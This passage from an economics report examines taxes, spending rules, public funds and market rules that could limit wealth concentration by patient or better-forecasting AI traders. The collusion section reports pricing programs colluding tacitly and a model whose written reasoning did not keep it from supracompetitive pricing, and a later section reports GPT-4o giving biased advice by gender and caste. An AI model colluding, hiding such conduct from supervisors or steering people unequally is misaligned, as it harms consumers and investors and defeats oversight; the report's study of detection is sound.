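Trammell and Patel argue that when people plan ahead, the tax code can stop concentration only if it takes a larger fraction of large fortunes than of small ones, counting all future taxes as well as this year's. The economist Pierre-Daniel Sarte showed in 1997 how a progressive income tax can stop concentration. In Becker's model, only the most patient household keeps its capital, because all households earn the same return. With a progressive tax, households earn different returns after tax, so each can settle at its own level of wealth.

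For example, suppose capital earns 5 per cent before tax. A household with a discount factor of 0.96 sells capital if the after-tax return is below about 4.2 per cent, so it stops saving when the tax rate on its next dollar of income reaches about 17 per cent. A household with a discount factor of 0.99 sells only if the after-tax return is below about 1 per cent, so it keeps saving until that tax rate reaches about 80 per cent. The second household ends up much richer, but both own capital.

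This works only if the top rate is high enough. At 50 per cent, the patient household would keep saving until the pre-tax return fell to about 2 per cent. That is too low for the other household even if it pays no tax, so it would sell everything.

In an automated economy, where returns may not fall as capital accumulates, a progressive tax has to equalise growth rates instead. To offset a 3-point gap in spending at a 5 per cent return, the patient owner's tax rate on investment income has to be 60 percentage points higher than everyone else's. At a 50 per cent return, it has to be only 6 points higher, because a smaller share of the higher return offsets the same gap. The tax brackets also have to rise with average wealth, or growth eventually pushes everyone into the top bracket and the tax becomes flat.

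Owners could try to avoid a progressive tax by splitting their wealth, much as Zucca's companies split their liability. Suppose the tax applies only to fortunes above $10 million, and a $1 billion fund divides itself into 100 companies with $10 million each. If each company counts as a separate taxpayer, none of them owes the tax. The government could prevent this with Zucca's remedy for liability, which is to add up everything under common control before applying the threshold. It would need to know who controlled each company, which would be hard if several companies owned one another and an AI managed them all.

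### Taxing wealth or taxing its income

If everyone earns the same return, a wealth tax and a tax on investment income can have the same effect. At a 5 per cent return, for instance, a 1 per cent wealth tax costs as much as a 20 per cent tax on the income. Their effects differ when some investors earn higher returns than others, as Fatih Guvenen and colleagues showed in their 2023 study *Use It or Lose It*.

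Suppose two investors have $1,000 each, and one earns 10 per cent while the other earns 2. A 25 per cent income tax takes $25 from the first and $5 from the second. A 1.5 per cent wealth tax takes $15 from each, so it raises the same $30.

| Tax | Better investor's return after tax | Other investor's return after tax | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of investment income | 7.5% | 1.5% | 6 points |
| 1.5% of wealth | 8.5% | 0.5% | 8 points |

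Guvenen and colleagues see the larger gap as an advantage of the wealth tax, because it leaves more money with people who use it productively. In their model of the American economy, replacing the capital income tax with a wealth tax benefits a newborn as much as raising their consumption by about 7 per cent throughout life.

Their high earners are entrepreneurs who produce more with the same capital. An AI trader that earns high returns by forecasting better takes much of its profit from other traders, so leaving it with more money would add less to output. A government worried mainly about AI traders' advantage in accuracy might therefore prefer to tax income. If it worried mainly about their patience, the choice of tax would matter less, since the two taxes treat people with equal returns alike.

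### Moving capital abroad

If one country raises its tax on capital, investors can put their money elsewhere. Trammell and Patel describe an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, who responds to a tax rise in one by making all new investments in the other. She would have twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the other after around a decade at a 5 per cent return, or within a year at a 100 per cent return. The shift is faster if her equipment wears out quickly, because she can let it run down in one country and replace it in the other.

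Automation would also let owners put their capital in more places. A factory now needs workers nearby, often with particular skills, but a factory run by robots could operate in an empty desert, at sea or eventually in space. Trammell and Patel therefore think that a progressive tax on capital would need international agreement, and that such an agreement would be harder to reach than it is today.

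A government can avoid part of the problem by taxing its residents on everything they own, wherever it is, because people move their money abroad more readily than they move themselves. It then needs other countries to report what its residents own there. A 2010 American law threatened foreign banks with a 30 per cent tax on payments from the United States unless they reported their American customers. The United States got much of the information it needed this way, and even Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy.

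That threat worked because the United States had a far larger economy than any tax haven. If capital could produce everything without workers, a haven that attracted enough of it might outgrow the countries trying to pressure it. Trammell and Patel hope that AI might help governments monitor one another and make binding commitments, but call this hope tenuous. An AI company with no human owner would add a difficulty, because it would have no home country to leave and could register wherever taxes were lowest.

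### Taxing inheritances

Trammell and Patel also suggest taxing large inheritances and using some of the money to top up small ones, perhaps with a payment to every child at birth. They expect this to be less of a deterrent to saving than a yearly tax, because people tend to care less about their heirs' spending than about their own. They cite an estimate that about half of inherited wealth is money its owners would have spent if they had lived longer.

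An inheritance tax would have to take about 59 per cent of a fortune every 30 years to cancel a growth gap of 3 per cent a year. If people lived longer and passed on their wealth only every 60 years, it would have to take about 83 per cent. A perpetual fund would not pay such a tax, because no death would trigger it. Britain deals with this by charging many trusts up to 6 per cent of their value every ten years, or about 0.6 per cent a year. That would cancel only a fifth of the patient fund's advantage.

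### Spending requirements

Governments can also limit patience directly, by requiring funds to spend a minimum share of their assets each year. American law sets this minimum at about 5 per cent for private charitable foundations. A patient fund under the same rule would lose its advantage from saving over households that spend 4 per cent of their wealth, but it would keep any advantage it had in forecasting.

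Trammell and Patel argue that the 5 per cent rule would matter very little in an automated economy, because returns could be many times higher. This depends on how much other people spend when returns are high. Suppose households spend half of their investment income. At a 5 per cent return, their wealth grows by 2.5 per cent a year, while a foundation that spends 5 per cent of its wealth does not grow at all. At a 50 per cent return, their wealth grows by 25 per cent and the foundation's by 45 per cent. The foundation grows faster than households once returns exceed 10 per cent. But if households always spend 4 per cent of their wealth, the foundation grows one percentage point a year more slowly than they do at any return. A rule that required foundations to spend half their income would stop them from outgrowing households in the first case.

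Foundations can also satisfy the current rule without giving money to anyone who needs it. They can make a grant to a donor-advised fund, an account from which a donor recommends gifts to charity. The grant counts as spending, even though the money can stay in the account for years. If the same AI managed both the foundation and the account, the grant would not reduce the wealth under its control.

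Trammell and Patel consider extending the requirement to individuals, who would have to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year or over a lifetime. If the government confiscated any shortfall, the rule would in effect be a 100 per cent tax on saving above the limit. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that people might avoid the rule by "spending" on things that are really investments, such as research. They also raise the possibility of a maximum spending rate, to stop families without wages from using up the capital they live on.

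### Limits on trusts

Limits on how long a trust may last are weaker than they were in the nineteenth century. Since 2010, new English trusts can last 125 years, and most can reinvest their income throughout. A fund that started with 1 per cent of all wealth and grew 3 per cent a year faster than the rest would hold about 30 per cent after 125 years, compared with 1.9 per cent after the 21 years that the old law often allowed. South Dakota and some other American states let trusts last forever.

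Reviving the old limits would do little about companies, which can also last forever and reinvest their profits. American tax law has a 20 per cent penalty for companies that keep more earnings than their business needs so that their shareholders avoid tax. A government could apply a similar penalty to investment companies that never paid out. But a forced payout reduces saving only if the recipients spend the money. Patient owners would reinvest it, so the rule would mainly stop founders from forcing less patient heirs to keep the money invested.

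### Publicly owned funds

A government could create a patient owner that belonged to everybody, instead of restraining other patient owners. Alaska has put part of its oil revenue into a public fund since the 1970s and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The dividend was $1,000 each in 2025. Norway's much larger fund owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares and pays for public services instead of sending people money.

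A public fund that spent only 1 per cent of its assets a year would grow as fast as the patient AI fund if it earned the same return. If the public fund began with 10 per cent of all wealth and the AI fund with 1 per cent, the public fund would stay ten times as large, however much wealth the two took from everyone else. A government could build such a fund in about a decade with a 1 per cent wealth tax, and would not need to keep collecting the tax afterwards.

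The dividends would be small at first. A fund that held a tenth of American household wealth, or about $17 trillion, would pay each American roughly $500 a year. Voters might want more of the money sooner, and politicians are already tempted to spend from such funds. Alaska's governor halved the dividend in 2016 to help close a budget gap, and the state now draws about 5 per cent of the fund's value each year. Norway aims to spend about 3 per cent. After about 115 years, a public fund that spent 3 per cent a year would have lost a tenfold lead over a private fund that spent 1 per cent.

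A very large public fund would also concentrate power in whoever controlled the government. Trammell and Patel argue that even if the state owned all capital, it would not have to plan the economy, because AI managers could run competing businesses for it. The public fund could also hire the same AI trader that its private rival uses. AI would then manage most wealth, but the public would own most of it.

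## Market rules that narrow the gap between traders

Market rules mostly limit what accurate traders can win from other people. They do little to narrow the wealth gap that comes from differences in saving, because a fund that spends 1 per cent of its wealth a year outgrows households that spend 4 per cent even if they never trade with each other.

### Restricting bets

Economists usually count a trade as an improvement if both sides want it. In *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, Blume and colleagues argue that this standard fails when people trade because they disagree. Suppose everyone in a town supports renovating its pedestrian mall, half because they expect it to attract crowds of tourists and half because they expect it to stay quiet. Whatever happens, half of them will be disappointed.

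Blume and colleagues therefore judge a market by how well traders do under the true probabilities, whatever the traders expected. Regulators don't know the true probabilities either, so Blume and colleagues consider a range of possible probabilities and beliefs. They score each market by how its worst-off trader does in the worst of these cases.

In the simulations, two people are equally patient, and each year chance decides which of them earns twice as much as the other. In a complete market they can insure each other fully. But suppose one of them puts her chance of a bad year at 55 per cent when it is 50. She buys more claims that pay out in bad years than she needs for insurance, and the extra claims lose money on average. After 100 years, her share of total consumption has fallen from 49 to 43 per cent on average, and she owes about three years' income, though she attributes her losses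 only to bad luck.

The table shows how much three restrictions help the worst-off person in the worst case, measured as a permanent increase in consumption. The true probability and people's beliefs can be anywhere between 45 and 55 per cent.

| Restriction | Gain over a complete market |
|---|---|
| People can only save or borrow at a fixed return | 22% |
| All claims are available, but debts cannot exceed two years' income | 20% |
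| All claims are available, but the government taxes trading | 14% |

If the two people can only save and borrow, they cannot bet on their incomes. The debt limit lets them bet but caps what either can lose. In a long simulation with this limit, the mistaken person averaged 48 per cent of consumption, compared with 28 per cent when she could borrow up to 16 years' income. The tax only slows her losses, and also her recovery after a run of bad luck.

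The restrictions also leave people with less insurance. When nobody's belief was more than one percentage point from the truth, the complete market did better than the market with only saving and borrowing. The best debt limit was 36 per cent of a year's income, just above the 33 per cent that people would borrow for insurance if they all agreed. Blume and colleagues offer these figures only as illustrations. Their model also leaves out production, so within it the restrictions cannot discourage investment.

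Everyone in these simulations is equally patient, so they show only how market rules affect the gap due to forecast accuracy. In a market with only saving and borrowing, an AI would gain nothing from better forecasts, but a patient AI fund would keep its whole advantage from spending less. Debt limits would partly reduce that advantage because, as in Becker's model, people who cannot borrow against their future wages cannot lose them to a more patient lender. But this would protect few people in an automated economy where few earned wages.

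In 2014, Itzhak Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler proposed a way to separate insurance from betting. Under their *no-betting criterion*, a trade is an improvement only if everyone who makes it expects to gain and they could all still expect to gain if they shared a single set of probabilities. A farmer who loses money in wet years and an umbrella maker who loses money in dry ones can swap claims to steady their incomes, and both can gain at the same probability of rain. But if an AI and a rival with steady incomes bet on rain only because they disagree, no single probability makes the bet good for both, since one side's expected winnings are the other's expected losses.

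The AI's winnings therefore don't count as an improvement, even if its forecast is right. The criterion also doesn't count the more accurate prices that such bets can produce. A regulator would find the criterion hard to apply, because the same rain claim can be insurance for a farmer and a bet for a fund.

A transaction tax discourages both useful trades, such as insurance, and mistaken bets. Eduardo Dávila showed in 2023 that if some people trade because of mistaken beliefs, and the government judges everyone's welfare by the same probabilities, some tax is worthwhile no matter how much useful trading there is. A very small tax does little harm because the only insurance trades it stops are the least valuable ones, and it reduces bets that were already too large.

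Such a tax could cut an AI's trading profits. In the earlier example of a share priced 0.5 per cent too low, a 0.2 per cent tax on purchases would cut the AI's best order from about $2.8 million to $1 million, and its profit from roughly $4,600 to $1,000. Since the AI would buy less, the share would also stay further below its true value. A patient fund that replaced a tenth of its shares each year would pay only 0.02 per cent of its wealth in annual tax.

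### Speed, leverage and position limits

Some traders profit by being first. Suppose good news raises a share's value from $100 to $100.05 while somebody's offer to sell at $100 is still open. Most exchanges process orders one at a time, so the first trader to respond gets the share for $100. Cramton, Budish and Shim, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, propose *frequent batch auctions*, in which the exchange collects orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them at a single price. Several fast traders would then bid against each other and push the price towards $100.05, so most of the gain would go to the seller.

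Several European exchanges already run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026). *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) notes a drawback: everyone has to wait for the next auction, including people in a hurry. The benefit to other investors is also small. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) cites research by Matteo Aquilina and colleagues on shares in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies. Races to trade first accounted for about 20 per cent of trading but cost investors only about 0.005 per cent, or 50 cents on a $10,000 trade. Even with auctions, an AI that forecasts better over days or months would keep its advantage.

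In *The Market Is the Reward*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) simulated a prediction market in which some people traded through AI agents and others traded slowly. When simple programs served as the agents, slow traders lost an average of 3.4 per episode without batch auctions and gained 9.2 with them. But the auctions did not protect slow traders in six simulated markets where Claude models supplied the agents' judgement.

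In this simulation, the advantage of having a better AI also depended on how the market paid its news monitor. When the market paid only for new evidence, people represented by Claude Sonnet earned 12.5 more per episode than people represented by the weaker Claude Haiku. When it paid for every report, they earned only 2.9 more, a difference small enough to be chance. But in the version with simple programs, paying for every report nearly tripled the number of contracts that paid out on the wrong outcome. A rule can therefore narrow the gap between traders by making the market settle contracts less accurately.

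Leverage limits, which cap how much traders can borrow to bet, protect people who would otherwise bet too much. If nobody could stake more than 10 per cent of their wealth, the stake that suits Kelly's gambler, someone with the same odds who wanted to stake 30 per cent would typically make money instead of losing most of what they had. The limit would also hold back better forecasters. Someone who wins 60 per cent of bets should stake 20 per cent, so the limit would cut the growth rate of her wealth by about a quarter.

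A leverage limit should tighten when prices become more volatile. The trading agents that Barton and colleagues studied did not cut their borrowing when volatility rose, and one combination of user settings accounted for 62 per cent of forced liquidations.

Position limits cap how much of an asset one trader may hold. They would make it harder for a large AI fund to push up a price and sell to trend-followers, but they can also help traders collude. In the earlier example, two well-informed traders earned more if they limited themselves to 2,500 shares each than if they competed. A position limit of 2,500 shares would give both of them the profits of collusion by preventing either from cheating and exceeding that amount.

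### Detecting collusion without an agreement

An antitrust violation generally requires an agreement, as *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes, so programs that learn to hold back without communicating may be doing nothing illegal. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) describes two proposals for supervising pricing programs. Joseph Harrington would have officials examine the programs' code and test how they behave. Jason Hartline and colleagues would apply a statistical test to the programs' decisions.

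One such test measures regret, the extra profit a program would have made by consistently acting differently. While the two colluding traders hold back, either could earn about $1,600 more per round by buying more shares. A program that repeatedly passes up this profit looks suspicious. Two competing traders have no regret, because neither can do better by changing its own order. The test could also catch programs that hold back through "artificial stupidity". It would flag honest but incompetent traders too, so it is better for deciding which programs need changing than for proving guilt.

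Other signs of collusion are less reliable. High profits can have other causes, as *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) points out. Price patterns can also mislead. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) examined 1,024 pairs of programs that had learned to set prices together. After one program cut its price, prices fell and then recovered, as if the other had punished it, but further checks found that it had not. When the researchers matched programs from different pairs, a measure of collusion fell by 80 per cent. A supervisor could run a similar test by placing copies of suspected programs in a simulated market with unfamiliar rivals.

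The reasoning that language models write out may not help supervisors much. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes an experiment in which the model whose written reasoning best matched its behaviour still kept prices above the competitive level. It also notes that a supervisor would need data from several firms to tell whether agents are colluding.

### Spreading the advantage

Governments could also help everyone else catch up with the best traders. The simplest way is to make a low-cost index fund the default for pension savings. Accurate traders can win almost nothing from people who hold index funds. These people also avoid most of the losses that Taiwan's individual investors suffered by trading.

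An index fund doesn't help people who have no savings. In 2022, 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares, according to Trammell and Patel. A default that takes contributions from wages can also narrow the gap in patience, if people don't offset the contributions by borrowing more. Britain began automatically enrolling employees in workplace pensions in 2012, and the share of employees with one rose from 47 per cent to 79 per cent by 2021.

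Sharing strong AI advice among traders would remove the gap in their forecasting accuracy. Suppose a fund gains 0.12 a year on its rivals from better forecasts, as in the multi-asset model of Fedyk and colleagues, and another 0.031 from greater patience. It would grow from 1 per cent of the market to half in about 30 years. If its rivals got the same forecasts and took similar risks, its only advantage would be patience, and the same growth would take 149 years.

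There is some evidence that advantages shrink as AI spreads. According to Chen and colleagues, Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang found that GPT-4 could predict share returns from company news, but the returns became less predictable as more investors used language models.

But access to AI does not guarantee equally good advice. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) found that GPT-4o steered women and members of marginalised castes towards cautious, lower-return choices more often than it did otherwise similar people. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) found that when a household's stated risk tolerance changed by one level, the recommended allocation moved by about 32 percentage points for people under 40 and by 24 to 26 points for people over 60.

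People may not notice that they have a worse AI. Chen and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in which AI agents traded goods for people. The same bike sold for $38 with Claude Haiku as the agent and $65 with the stronger Claude Opus, yet participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. Customers might not complain about worse advice, so a government that wanted people to have equally good advice would have to test it.

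Small investors also need access to the same investments as large ones. Suppose it costs $100,000 to investigate a private company. Someone with $10,000 can't pay for that, but 1,000 such people can if they each contribute 1 per cent of their savings. Trammell and Patel suggest letting some banks invest deposits more freely, perhaps with stronger deposit insurance. They also suggest making it easier for fast-growing firms to go public, or taxing private firms differently from public ones.

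These proposals have drawbacks. If a bank's investments failed, deposit insurance could pass the losses to taxpayers. Weakening disclosure rules to make it easier for companies to go public would also make it easier to mislead small investors.

### When many portfolios use similar AI

Another drawback of shared advice is that investors who use similar AI may all sell at once. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites evidence that trading in companies that are hard to analyse became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch. More capable models may also give more similar answers. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two strong models from different companies made more similar errors than two weak models from the same company.

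In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated a market of 20 shares in which AI agents managed 5 per cent of the wealth. One company supplied the model for about 80 per cent of clients, in line with chatbot use in September 2026. The agents followed programmed rules, but Kohli used measurements of real models to set how similar their opinions were. However many clients they served, the agents' opinions varied only as much as those of about two independent investors.

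Automatic safety rules were the main cause of the worst market-wide falls. Some agents cut their holdings when prices became volatile, and others halved them after a 15 per cent loss. Their selling pushed prices down and made the market more volatile, which triggered more selling. The agents' shared opinions did not cause these falls, because an agent that prefers one company to another sells shares in one and buys shares in the other, which takes little money out of the market.

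The table shows how several remedies changed the size of an extreme five-day fall caused by the agents, meaning a fall so large that only 1 per cent of five-day periods would have a larger one.

| Remedy | Change in the size of the fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular AI providers instead of one dominant one | About 0% |
| Much more personalised opinions | +6% |
| Random variation added to opinions | Up to +12% |
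| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| A cap on the agents' trading when it surges | −35% |
| Different safety thresholds for different clients | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

Combining these remedies had no measurable cost to clients. In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents managing 10 per cent of the market deepened the fall by about 8.6 percentage points without the remedies and 2.5 points with them. In a replay of 2008, the agents sold early and bought back before the market reached its lowest point, so they did not deepen the total fall.

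Using more providers did help in one case. When Kohli made the dominant provider's model too pessimistic for five days, its clients' selling pushed the market down by about 1 per cent. The same error at one of ten equal providers pushed it down by only 0.2 per cent.

The simulation leaves out professional traders who might buy when the agents sell, or sell ahead of them. A patient fund could profit from crashes caused by the agents' selling because it does not need to sell. If the selling pushed prices 8.6 per cent too low, a fund that moved a tenth of its wealth from cash into shares would gain about 0.9 per cent of its wealth once prices recovered. The fund would need nearly four months to gain as much on its rivals by spending less than they do.

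The table compares the rules and proposals.

| Rule | Gap it acts on | Main cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer assets to bet on | Accuracy | Less insurance | Moderate: theory and small simulated economies |
| Debt limits | Accuracy, and patience where people earn wages | Less insurance | Moderate: proofs and simulations |
| Transaction tax | Accuracy, mainly of frequent traders | Less insurance and less accurate prices | Moderate: proof that some tax helps in a model |
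| Frequent batch auctions | Speed | Waiting to trade | Strong that speed races exist; mixed on protecting slow traders |
| Leverage limits | Bet sizing | Limits good bets too | Strong in theory; some trading records |
| Position limits | Market power | Can reproduce the effects of collusion | Weak: simple examples |
| Tests for collusion | Market power | May flag poor traders | Weak for financial markets: mostly pricing simulations |
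| Index funds by default | Accuracy, and patience if contributions are automatic | Fewer investors research companies | Strong: arithmetic and trading records |
| Shared AI advice | Accuracy | Similar mistakes and synchronised selling | Strong in theory; early evidence from markets |
| Pooling into private companies | Access to higher returns | Risk to taxpayers or small investors | Weak: untested proposals |
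| Varied safety thresholds, slower trades and trading caps | None directly; reduces synchronised selling | Little in the model | Weak to moderate: one simulation tested under many assumptions |
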